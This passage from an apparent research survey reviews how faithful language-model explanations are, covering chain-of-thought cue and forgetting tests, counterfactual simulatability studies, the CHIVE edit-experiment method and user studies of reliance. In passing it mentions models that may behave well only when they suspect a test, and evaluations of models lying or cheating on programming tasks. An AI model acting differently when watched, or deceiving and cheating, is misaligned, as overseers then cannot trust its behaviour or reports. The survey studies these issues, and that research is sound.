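Zaman and Srivastava ran two other tests on chains of thought that had failed the cue test. In the first, they replaced the reasoning with three dots, and a chain of thought passed if the answer changed. In the second, they trained the model to forget the content of one reasoning step at a time, and a chain of thought passed if forgetting any one step changed the answer. For Llama 3.2 3B, up to 60% passed the first test, and at least half of those they could assess passed the second. Gemma 3 4B's chains of thought passed the first test more often than the second.

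These results can all be correct, because the cue test checks whether the text reports a particular influence, while the other two check whether the text, or the knowledge behind it, affects the answer. The one-sided argument prompted by the cardiology form could fail the cue test and pass the other two.

By training models on one measure at a time, Sun and colleagues also showed how much the measures agree. They distinguished *contextual* measures, which change or analyze the text the model reads and writes, from *parametric* measures, which change the model's weights, as the forgetting test does. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion weights and two sets of multiple-choice questions.

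| Trained on | Measured on | Comparisons that improved |
|---|---|---|
| Forgetting test | Contextual measures | 47 of 55 |
| A contextual measure | Forgetting test | 40 of 48 |
| A contextual measure | Another contextual measure | 96 of 144 |

(The last row covers only the four measures that alter the chain of thought.)

Sun and colleagues conclude that the forgetting test is the more reliable training target, although the first two rows are almost equal as percentages, at 85% and 83%. The clearer difference is in the size of the gains. Training on a contextual measure improved the forgetting score by about 21% to 83% as much as training on the forgetting test directly, depending on the measure and the dataset. All of these gains were small, and on one dataset even direct training raised the forgetting score by only about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

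Two of the contextual measures seemed to conflict. One adds a mistake to the reasoning and rewards the model for changing its answer, while the other paraphrases the reasoning and rewards the model for keeping its answer. Training on the first worsened scores on the second in 8 of 12 cases. A model can become more sensitive to every change in its reasoning, including changes that should not matter.

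Higher scores also don't always mean that the rationale reveals more about the decision. In one example, a model had to pick a good way to improve health. Before training, it chose "a spa trip" but wrote that spas might not improve health in general. Afterward, it made the same choice and wrote that spas provide rest, which the question had described as healthy. The new rationale supports the answer better, but nobody knows whether it more accurately describes how the model decided.

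The tests also give conflicting results on whether larger models are more faithful. Siegel and colleagues found that faithfulness clearly improved with size, while Matton and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 higher scores than two more advanced models. Parcalabescu and Frank could neither find nor rule out a relationship. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found improvement with size among open models but no clear trend among commercial ones. A claim that a model's rationales are faithful therefore means little unless it specifies the test and the task.

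## Do explanations help an observer predict the model's other answers?

If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. Researchers call this form of simulatability *counterfactual simulatability*. The observer sees one answer with its explanation, then predicts the model's answer to a related input. The new input must differ from the original because a rationale for an answer such as "high risk" usually gives that answer away. Researchers often call these related inputs counterfactuals even when the model's answer stays the same, whereas a counterfactual explanation must describe a change to the input that changes the answer. Early tests used people, but most recent ones use model judges.

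### Generality and precision

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. GPT-4 answered yes, and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people seldom eat pork. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, and a reader would expect from it that GPT-4 would also answer yes for pork belly, but it answered no.

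To measure how often this happens, Chen and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write up to ten related questions for each explanation. Annotators then judged whether the explanation implied an answer to each one. They could use common sense, so "Omnivores can use chopsticks" implies that pigs can. "Omnivores can eat meat" implies nothing about pigs and chopsticks, so the researchers would drop that question. They scored the remaining questions in two ways:

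- precision = share of the questions on which the implied answer matches the model's actual answer
- generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of the questions

If an explanation implies answers to six questions and the model gives five of those answers, the explanation's precision is 83%. An explanation that covers only near-repeats of the same question has low generality, even if every prediction from it is right. One way to measure how similar two questions are is the share of content words they have in common. "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" and "Is it hard to find pepperoni in Casablanca?" share three of their six distinct content words, so their similarity is 0.5.

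Chen and colleagues tested explanations on yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, and on choices between two replies to an online post. Three annotators who passed an entrance test judged each related input. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.50 for the yes/no questions and 0.27 for the replies. GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other (0.49 and 0.30), so the researchers used people for the yes/no questions and GPT-4 for the replies. The table shows the precision of each kind of explanation.

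| | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | GPT-3.5, post-hoc | GPT-4, chain of thought | GPT-4, post-hoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | 77% | 77% | 81% | 84% |
| Choice of reply | 86% | 85% | 93% | 92% |

The researchers expected chains of thought to be more precise, because they can influence the answer, but found no clear difference. The measure could detect bad explanations, since precision fell from 83% to 38% when the researchers forced a model to justify an answer it had rejected.

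Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate how plausible the explanations were. Across the four explanations of the same input, plausibility and precision had a correlation of only about 0.02. Annotators' plausibility ratings correlated with each other at about 0.38, so disagreement between raters does not explain the near-zero correlation. Chen and colleagues concluded that training models to write explanations people like may not make the models easier to predict. However, the small number of related inputs may have hidden a modest correlation. The yes/no questions had only about six usable related inputs per explanation, so one wrong prediction changed the precision by about 17 percentage points.

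### Why a baseline is needed

Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people would have predicted the answers without the explanations, so a precision of 80% may not mean the explanations helped. The models answered 76% of the original yes/no questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, someone who knew the right answers could have predicted the models' answers about 76% of the time without reading an explanation.

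Researchers therefore need two measurements. In both, the observer sees the original input, the model's answer and the related input, but only in one does the observer also see the explanation. The difference in accuracy is the *simulatability gain*. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* divides it by the largest gain that was possible:

Normalized Simulatability Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

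Normalized gain is the fraction of an observer's prediction errors that explanations remove. If explanations raise accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 0.33. A gain of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no benefit, and a negative gain means the explanations made predictions worse. The same ten-point rise produces a larger gain when accuracy starts higher, so a rise from 0.85 to 0.95 gives 0.67. This makes the measure unstable when observers already predict nearly every answer correctly.

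### How much explanations helped

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. It used seven datasets: three on disease, three on employees, incomes and bank customers, and one of moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In every dataset except the dilemmas, the related input was another row that differed in at most two features. For example, a model might explain its prediction for one employee, and the observer would predict its answer for a colleague who had a different degree and had worked at the company longer. The study drew 1,000 pairs from each dataset and used five models as judges to predict the answers.

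Explanations helped for every model, as the table shows for some of them.

| Model explained | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 66% | 70% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70% | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73% | 82% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 81% | 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72% | 80% | 28% |

The benefit also depended on the judge. Explanations raised the accuracy of Qwen3-32B, the weakest judge, from 65% to 77%, and that of Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, from 79% to 84%. The normalized gains were 34% and 23%, so normalizing does not remove the judge's influence.

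Part of the improvement came from judges less often assuming that a changed input meant a changed answer. When the model's answer had stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation, depending on the judge, and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Because a rationale gives reasons for the original answer, it might make a judge expect that answer again even if it contains no information about how the model decides.

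The normalized gain also varied widely by topic. It was 43% for diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all four Gemma models made predictions worse. Gemma 3 12B's gain on the moral dilemmas was −30%.

### Explanations that mislead every judge

In one dilemma, a self-driving car with failed brakes can continue into a barrier and kill the four men inside, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 chose to continue. It explained that the number of deaths was equal and that staying on course is generally better than steering into pedestrians. The researchers then swapped only the genders. A reader of the explanation would expect the car to stay on course again, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same after appealing to a similar principle. In both versions, each model chose the outcome in which the men died.

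The researchers called an explanation "highly misleading" if all five judges predicted wrongly after reading it. This happened in 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model and 6% to 9% for the larger models they reported. The term may be too strong for some of these, because the definition does not require any judge to have been right before reading the explanation.

Random variation may also account for some of the failures, since the researchers collected only one answer per input from each model. To estimate its effect, they sampled repeated answers from two models and calculated how well an ideal judge that knew each model's most common answer to every question would do. The ideal judge's normalized gain was 78% for Qwen3-32B, compared with 36% for the real judges, and 91% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35%. Randomness therefore explains a minority of the remaining errors.

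In the income predictions, misleading explanations were 1.6 times as common when the two people differed in education as when they did not, but a difference in race, sex or age did not make them more common. These results do not fit the pattern the dilemma might suggest, that models hide social bias in particular.

### Do models know themselves better than others do?

Any sensible explanation might help a judge, regardless of its source. To check this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family's model that had given the same answer. They used judges from outside both families.

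In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee who had recently joined a company's sales department would leave soon. GPT-5.2's explanation emphasized her short time at the company, while Claude's emphasized her low salary for someone of her age and education. In the related input, she had a postgraduate degree and had been there for three to five years. GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five judges predicted each model's second answer correctly when given that model's explanation, and incorrectly when given the other model's.

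Such clear cases must be uncommon, because the average difference was small.

| Model family | Normalized gain, own explanations | Normalized gain, other models' explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

A model's own explanations helped judges more than other models' explanations did, and the difference was statistically reliable in every model family. However, other models' explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. Since judges were wrong about 28% of the time without an explanation, using the model's own explanation instead of another model's adds roughly one correct prediction per 100.

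The paper attributes the advantage to "privileged self-knowledge", meaning information about a model that outside observers cannot get. Hidden reasoning is probably not the whole source, since the Gemma models have none and still showed an advantage, as did GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

But the comparison does not show that the information was unavailable to an observer. The other models explained their own answers, which happened to match GPT-5.2's, and did not try to explain GPT-5.2. An outside model that had studied hundreds of GPT-5.2's answers might explain them as well as GPT-5.2 does, but the experiment did not test this.

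Similarity offers a simpler account. A model that gives great weight to an employee's time at the company may also tend to write about it, because both tendencies come from the same training. Its explanation would then fit its decisions better than another model's explanation would, even if it never examined how it had decided. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research in which models predicted other models better the more similar the two were, and a model's advantage in predicting itself was no larger than expected from this pattern. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) likewise reports that similarity largely explained the advantage in a test of judgments about language.

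In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to describe their own internal workings and those of other models. Each model was described best by itself, even when the other models were more capable. But for one kind of description, models also did better the more similar they were to the model being described, so the result could reflect either self-knowledge or similarity. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* excluded explanations from other models in the same family, which made the comparison models less similar than they could have been. Using explanations from a closely related model would be a stricter control.

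Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access would not be enough to show introspection in the strong sense. The model would also have to represent its own internal state as such, not just use it. For example, a model might predict its answer to an imagined patient by processing the description as usual and reporting the result. It would then be using something outsiders lack without observing its own reasoning.

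The doctor can benefit from an explanation that predicts the model well, whether or not it comes from introspection. Because the model's own explanations have only a small advantage, she would lose little, on average, by reading an explanation from a different model that gave the same answer.

### Comparing forms of explanation

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, compared written rationales with *verbalized attributions*, sentences identifying the parts of the input that mattered most. They made 1,204 pairs of questions from a reading test in which a model answers questions about a Wikipedia passage and should abstain if the passage does not contain the answer. Both questions in a pair were about the same passage. The model explained its answer to one, and a judge, GPT-5 mini, predicted its answer to the other. They tested three models, from the Llama, Mistral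 and Qwen families, with 7 to 8 billion parameters each.

Hong and Roth scored each part of a passage by how much altering it affected the model's answer, then inserted the highest-scoring sentence or word into a fixed template, such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". They also had GPT-4o mini rewrite the sentence and word as one fluent sentence. The table shows the change in how often the judge predicted the exact answer, averaged over the three models.

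| Explanation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Most important word, in a template | −0.3 | 10 |
| Most important sentence, in a template | +13.8 | 37 |
| That sentence and word, in a template | +8.6 | 46 |
| The same material, rewritten fluently | +2.1 | 31 |
| Post-hoc rationale | +3.5 | 23 |
| Chain of thought | +21.5 | 33 |

Chains of thought helped most for all three models, and rewriting the attributions as fluent text removed most of their benefit. When Hong and Roth repeated the test with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, using only the Llama model's explanations, chains of thought still helped by 17.9 points. The benefit of the important sentence shrank from 16.9 points to 3.9, so that benefit depends heavily on the judge.

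A likely reason for the large gains is that the judge lacked the passage. The judge prompts that Hong and Roth printed contain both questions, the model's first answer and, in one condition, the explanation, but not the passage. An explanation that quotes or describes the passage would therefore help the judge answer the second question, even if it revealed nothing about the model.

In one of their examples, the judge had to predict the model's answer to the question of when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, the judge predicted a date. With the chain of thought, the judge learned that the passage mentions only an Office of *Western* Medicine and correctly predicted that the model would abstain.

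The effect of rewriting fits this account. In another example, the important sentence described a method invented in 1804 for reducing heat loss and the engine Arthur Woolf patented in 1805. The fluent version kept only the patent, which was enough to explain the model's answer but left out facts that could help with another question. Content can't explain everything, though, because adding the important word to the full sentence reduced the benefit.

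As a control, Hong and Roth replaced the sentence identified as important for the Llama model with a random one from the passage. The benefit fell from 16.9 points to 4.5. They concluded that the attribution method selects sentences that reveal something about the model. But a sentence that contains the answer to one question may also be more informative about the passage than a random one, so the benefit could still come from learning about the passage rather than the model.

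### Learning about the model or about the task

Hong and Roth gave the judge one model's chain of thought and had it predict another model's answers, to separate what chains of thought revealed about a model from what they revealed about the passage. Some models are easier to predict than others, so a fair comparison keeps the predicted model the same and varies the explanation, as in each row below.

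| Model whose answers the judge predicted | Own chain of thought | Llama's | Mistral's | Qwen's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +24.0 | – | +19.0 | +22.8 |
| Mistral | +18.4 | +16.3 | – | +17.4 |
| Qwen | +22.3 | +20.1 | +21.8 | – |

A model's own chain of thought always predicted its answers best, but by only 0.4 to 5 points. Hong and Roth conclude that most of the benefit came from information about the task. But on a more lenient score that gives partial credit, Mistral's chain of thought predicted Qwen's answers slightly better than Qwen's own did.

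Their second experiment avoids the problem of the missing passage. They trained a small model to imitate a larger one's answers, with or without training it on the larger model's explanations, and tested it on new questions, giving it the passage but no explanation. Training on chains of thought raised its agreement with the Llama model by 15.3 points and with the Mistral model by 3.3. Training on verbalized attributions had almost no effect. The small model might still have learned to read passages better, which would bring its answers closer to those of any competent model.

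A judge can also do well by solving the task. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models judge how a classifier would label texts, such as whether it would label the subject of a biography a dentist or a surgeon. The classifier had mislabeled half of the test texts, so a judge that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, judges that knew only the task and the possible labels scored over 70%. To reach 70%, a judge must share at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes.

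These predictions changed little when the judges also received explanations, whether word attributions, rationales or descriptions of the concepts the classifier used. For one set of biographies, a misleading description of the concept behind "dentist" led to the same average score as a sensible one. Poché and colleagues suspect that the judges relied mostly on prior knowledge of the task. The judges had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so stronger judges might use explanations better.

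Hiding the label names created another problem. When the researchers replaced "surgeon" with "Class_0", the best-scoring explanation only revealed that Class_0 meant surgeon. This helped the judge decode the labels but didn't describe how the classifier worked. The researchers recommend including such an explanation as a baseline and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong, because its errors distinguish it from other competent systems.

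The results in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* are less open to this objection. On questions about the patients, employees and customers, GPT-5.2 was right about 67% of the time and Gemma 3 27B about 50%, but judges who saw the explanations predicted both models' answers more than 80% of the time. The judges could not have done this just by giving correct answers. They also saw the full description of each person, so the explanation did not have to supply missing facts.

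Comparisons between models cannot fully separate the two kinds of learning either. If most models base their heart disease ratings on age and blood pressure, another model's explanation that cites both also describes the doctor's model accurately. The small advantage of self-explanations therefore reflects only what is specific to one model. The rest of the benefit comes from both facts about the task and reasons the models share.

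### How the related inputs affect the result

These studies used very different methods to choose related inputs. Chen and colleagues had language models write questions to fit each explanation, then kept only the questions that the explanation implied an answer to. Their precision scores therefore leave out cases where an explanation gives no guidance. The pairs in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* include such cases because the researchers chose the related inputs without looking at the explanations.

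The two questions in each of Hong and Roth's pairs share a passage but may have little else in common. In one pair, the first question is what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, which the passage does not answer because the proclamation was in 2014. The second is what type of group the Islamic State is. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of why the model abstained on the first question would give a judge little reason to expect any particular answer to the second.

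This difference may help explain why the studies disagree about chains of thought. Hong and Roth found them far more helpful than post-hoc rationales, while *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that the Qwen models' chains of thought helped less than the explanations they wrote for users. Hong and Roth's chains were about 33 words long and gave the judge information about a passage it could not see. The Qwen chains averaged 722 words, compared with 135 for the explanations, and the judge already had all the facts. In such long chains, the judge may have had trouble finding the few factors that mattered.

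How much an explanation helps also depends on how different the new input is from the original. If a new patient is almost identical to the original one, the doctor can usually predict without help that the model will give the same answer. If he is very different, she needs to know things that the explanation didn't cover. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model explains that a hummingbird weighs more than a pea by comparing their weights. To predict whether it would say that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer has to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, the normalized gain for Qwen3-32B fell steadily as the number of features in which the two inputs could differ rose from one to three to five.

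Using real rows from a dataset avoids impossible patients, but it limits the test to decisions that fit in a table. When the researchers applied their measure to written questions about social stereotypes, with a language model making the edits, the normalized gain was 9% for Qwen3-32B and 3% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for both on the main datasets. The topic may explain the drop as much as the method does, since the moral dilemmas also produced low gains. Either way, a doctor who wants to know whether explanations will help her predict a model needs results from tests in which doctors read explanations about patients like hers. Most of the predictions here were made by language models, although Hong and Roth also tested people in an earlier study.

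## Can explanations of open-ended answers be tested?

When a model answers either "high risk" or "low risk", an observer can predict its answer and check the prediction with one more query. But the heart patient's doctor might also ask the model to summarize his records or suggest what he should do next. Editing the records can't flip a summary, because a summary has no opposite, and the model would probably word it differently if she asked again.

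Counterfactual explanations are supposed to identify a change to the input that changes the output. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) explains that this is a problem when running the same prompt twice can also change the output. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2026) accordingly allows that a counterfactual about such a model may state only what the output *might* have been.

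### From single answers to rates

Goethals and colleagues choose one property of the text, such as negative sentiment, and use a classifier to score each response for it. They run a prompt x many times and combine the scores, for example into an average:

r(x) = (1/n) Σ c(yᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the model's i-th response and c is the classifier's score. If c is 1 for responses with the property and 0 for the rest, r(x) is the *rate* of the behavior. A counterfactual explanation is then a set of words such that removing all of them moves r(x) across a chosen threshold, but removing only some of them does not.

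In one example, GPT-2 responded 100 times to the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". The average sentiment was negative, although some stories were positive. Without "horrible", the average rose above zero, so the word explains the negative average. But many stories were still negative, so removing "horrible" might not have been enough if the user had wanted almost no very negative stories. The explanation therefore depends on a threshold that the user has to choose.

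The result also depends on the number of runs. In a test with news headlines, Goethals and colleagues ran each version of a prompt ten times and counted a word as an explanation if hiding it left fewer than five right-leaning stories. Suppose a headline produces such stories 60% of the time, and hiding a certain word doesn't change that. Ten runs without the word would still produce four or fewer right-leaning stories about 17% of the time, so some of these explanations may be due to chance.

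A model's written explanations can also vary between runs, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note, so a test of one explanation covers only one of those a user might have received. *Self-CTRL* (2026) compares a model's general description of its behavior with what the model does. For example, a model might say that it refuses requests for discriminatory text. Researchers can request such text and check whether the model refuses, however it words the refusal.

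### Scoring a prediction about free text

A reader may be able to predict some of a summary's content, though usually not its wording. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used this to extend simulatability to two open-ended tasks: summarizing news articles and answering medical questions from a Taiwanese health website.

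GPT-4 Turbo wrote each answer and explanation, split the explanation into small units, and wrote three related inputs. Student annotators then checked which units appeared in each related input and in the model's response to it. For news, a related article counted only if it contained everything the explanation mentioned. The score was

precision = units that appear in the new summary / units in the explanation

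Suppose the explanation is that a summary should include the key event, a quotation and the number of people affected. If a new article contains all three but its summary leaves out the quotation, the explanation's precision is 67%.

For medical questions, the researchers separated patient details, such as "frequent sneezing", from suggestions. A related question had to contain all the details, and precision was the share of suggestions that reappeared in the answer to that question.

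| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| Related inputs containing every required unit | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, chain of thought | 81% | 51% |
| Precision, post-hoc rationale | 89% | 59% |

As a check, the researchers had the model follow its original explanation when it wrote the new answers, and precision rose to 100%. They concluded that the low medical scores came from the model departing from its explanations, not from the scoring. But sometimes a model should depart from its explanation. In one of their examples, someone has chest pain during exercise, and a model suggests a longer warm-up. If the person adds that they recently started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model might tell them to stop taking it. The new fact justifies different advice for the same symptoms, so the change doesn't show that the first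 explanation was unfaithful.

The high scores for news are also hard to interpret, because nobody measured how well readers could predict the summaries without an explanation. The model was prompted to avoid any details of the article, so it gave explanations such as "include the key event", which most readers would expect any summary to do.

Limpijankit and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and three models writing the explanations. Precision ranged from 66% to 93% for news and from 46% to 66% for medical advice. For news, chains of thought were more precise than post-hoc rationales, the reverse of the result with human annotators.

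### Finding the cause of a surprising response

*Would this change your answer?* presents CHIVE, short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits, which looks for causes by experiment. It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** A model responds 30 times to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Another model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of the responses to a prompt. It also writes a yes/no question for detecting the behavior in a single response.
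3. **Investigate.** An AI agent edits the prompt in 5 to 15 different ways. After each edit, the first model responds 30 more times, and a classifier uses the yes/no question to measure the new rate.
4. **Verify.** A model judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range incorrectly in 26 of 30 responses, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Other edits helped to narrow down the cause:

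| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original | 87% |
| The function without the surrounding program | 93% |
| A comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Both renamed, to "a" and "b" | 3% |

Names that suggest limits seem to mislead Gemma, most of all when "max" and "min" appear together. The drop from 87% to 73% could easily be random variation, so it doesn't show that the comment helped.

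The researchers allowed for such variation by turning only clear results into test questions. Each question is a claim that an edit changes the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. They labeled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out claims in between. If a behavior has a 50% chance of occurring with or without the edit, its measured rates in two batches of 30 responses will differ by at least 15 points about a quarter of the time, but almost never by 50.

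The false claims are plausible because the agent had thought each of those edits worth testing. The researchers also removed claims if the cause was vague, the result couldn't be reproduced, or the edit changed several things at once. For Gemma, removing these claims and balancing the true and false ones reduced the set from 4,433 to 1,294. The researchers did not use the agent's written explanations as an answer key, since many were probably incomplete or partly wrong.

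### Can other tools predict the effects of edits?

The researchers first tested three interpretability tools that read a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes while processing text. An activation oracle answers questions about the activations, a natural-language autoencoder describes them in words, and a sparse autoencoder breaks them down into labeled features. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the prompt and Gemma's response and, with or without one of the tools, estimated the probability that each claim was true.

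The researchers scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5. Opus scored 0.814 without tools and between 0.808 and 0.812 with them. The tools didn't help GPT-5.5 either, and the natural-language autoencoder lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.654.

The tools' output usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behavior, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. They could also mislead the predictor. In one case, the user had not named a Twitch channel, but Gemma looked up "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would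 make no difference.

This result covers only behavior that an edit to the prompt can change. One of the researchers argues, in a comment on the forum version of the work (*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*), that the tools may be more useful where such edits are hard to make. For example, a model might refrain from causing harm only because it suspects a test, and it is difficult to write a version of the test that looks real. *Would this change your answer?* still recommends treating causal claims based on these tools as only suggestive.

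### Training models to predict themselves

Training worked better. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B to answer "yes" or "no" to about 37,000 and 40,000 claims about their own behavior, respectively. On new investigations, both models scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which had no such training. This held even for prompts from a different source, an automated tool that puts models in risky scenarios.

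The models also got better at reporting the influence of planted hints, which the training data did not target. In one test, a user gave an opinion on a moral dispute, and the model had to say whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always said yes. Afterward, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it had not. The larger model always said no before training. Afterward, it said yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 0% of those where it had not.

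This ability doesn't seem to require introspection. Llama 3.1 8B, trained on claims about Qwen3-8B, predicted Qwen as well as Qwen predicted itself, and the reverse was also true.

By contrast, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) found an advantage for self-prediction with Qwen3.6-27B. Part of the training used CHIVE's method, but the model had to predict the rate of a behavior after an edit. The penalty was the squared error, so predicting 80% for a behavior with a true rate of 30% would give a penalty of 0.5², or 0.25. In tests for misbehavior such as lying and cheating on programming tasks, the model's average AUROC was 0.907. Two larger models trained on the same data about Qwen scored 0.684 and 0.647. The two studies used different models, data and tests, so it isn't clear why their results differ.

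### Do the models' own explanations help?

A yes/no prediction is only useful to someone who already has an edit in mind. The doctor would rather ask "Why did you suggest that?" and learn of a cause she hadn't considered. CHIVE therefore also asked the two Qwen models to explain their behavior. Five model judges, from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8, read the prompt and response, then the explanation, and predicted whether its claims were true.

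Before training, neither model's explanations helped any of the judges. The researchers then trained the models on the agent's written explanations. The new explanations helped the weaker judges but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the explanations described the effects of edits confidently but often incorrectly.

The results on planted hints were also mixed. After training, Qwen3-8B cited the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where it had influenced the answer and 82% of those where it had not, so its explanations were almost no help in telling the two apart. The larger model did better, at 61% and 31%.

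### Why were the results on tables better?

Every model's explanations helped the judges in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, where the models mostly made yes/no decisions about rows of a table. The CHIVE researchers suggest that the type of task may account for the difference. Two employees in the table study differed in at most two features, so a short explanation had a good chance of mentioning what had changed. A long conversation contains many more possible causes, so an explanation could name several real ones and still miss the edit.

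Even without an explanation, the judges in the CHIVE test also had more information than those in the table study. They saw the model's whole response, which might already contain its reasons, whereas the judges in the table study saw only the model's yes or no.

Differences between the models seem less important. Explanations from even the tiny Qwen 3 0.6B helped on tables, while those from Qwen3.5-397B did not help on open-ended responses. CHIVE's main tests turned off the models' reasoning, but the Gemma models' explanations helped in the table study even though those models had no reasoning mode. Strong judges have less to gain from explanations, but the untrained models' explanations didn't help even the weakest judge.

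Selecting for surprising behavior may matter more. Suppose a common-sense explanation is right for 95 of 100 responses. A random sample would show that such explanations usually work, but a search for surprising behavior would keep the five failures and discard most of the rest. In one investigation, Qwen3-8B had to pick two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, and wrote in its chain of thought that the show had been a big hit. But the show was first on the list, and when the agent moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

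The doctor is also more likely to ask for an explanation when an answer surprises her, so results on surprising behavior may be more relevant to her. But neither study separated the effect of selecting surprising behavior from the effect of the task. Researchers could separate them by testing explanations of ordinary open-ended responses, or of only the surprising decisions about tables.

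## How do user studies measure usefulness?

Predictions by model judges are only indirect evidence that an explanation would help the doctor. To test usefulness directly, researchers give people one of two tasks. In a *prediction task*, which measures simulatability, participants predict the model's answers. In a *decision task*, they answer the question themselves, with the model's answer and explanation as advice. The doctor faces a decision task. When researchers use a prediction task as a substitute for real decisions, they call it a *proxy task*.

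### Predicting the model and deciding with its help

An explanation can help with one task and not the other. The rationale about age and blood pressure might help the doctor predict the model's answers without showing her which were right, while a list of the evidence for and against heart disease might help her tell which were right but not predict them.

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested the same explanations on both tasks. Participants looked at photographs of 24 meals, and the question was whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. A simulated AI system answered 75% of the questions correctly. It explained its answers either by showing four similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognized.

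In the prediction task, 183 people guessed the system's answers. They were right 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, and 62% of them preferred the example meals. In the decision task, 65 people answered the questions with the system's advice and explanations, and 63% preferred the ingredient lists. But when the system was wrong, people answered correctly 63% of the time with the example meals and only 48% with the ingredient lists. The prediction task did not reveal this difference, and most people in the decision task preferred the explanations that led to fewer correct answers when the system was wrong.

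Buçinca and colleagues think the reason is mental effort. People have to study the explanation to do the prediction task, but when making a decision they can skip it and accept the advice. When 11 people were asked to think aloud while deciding, 8 preferred the example meals, as people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations, though 11 people are too few to be sure.

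The experiment provides weaker evidence about simulatability tests that use a new input, because its participants saw an explanation of the answer they had to predict, along with the meal's true fat content.

### Measures of reliance

In a decision task, researchers can compare each final answer with the model's answer and the correct one. The simplest measures are:

- **Accuracy:** the share of all final answers that are correct.
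- **Agreement with right answers:** the share of the model's right answers that people accept.
- **Overreliance:** the share of the model's wrong answers that people accept.
- **Error recovery:** the share of the model's wrong answers that people replace with the correct one.

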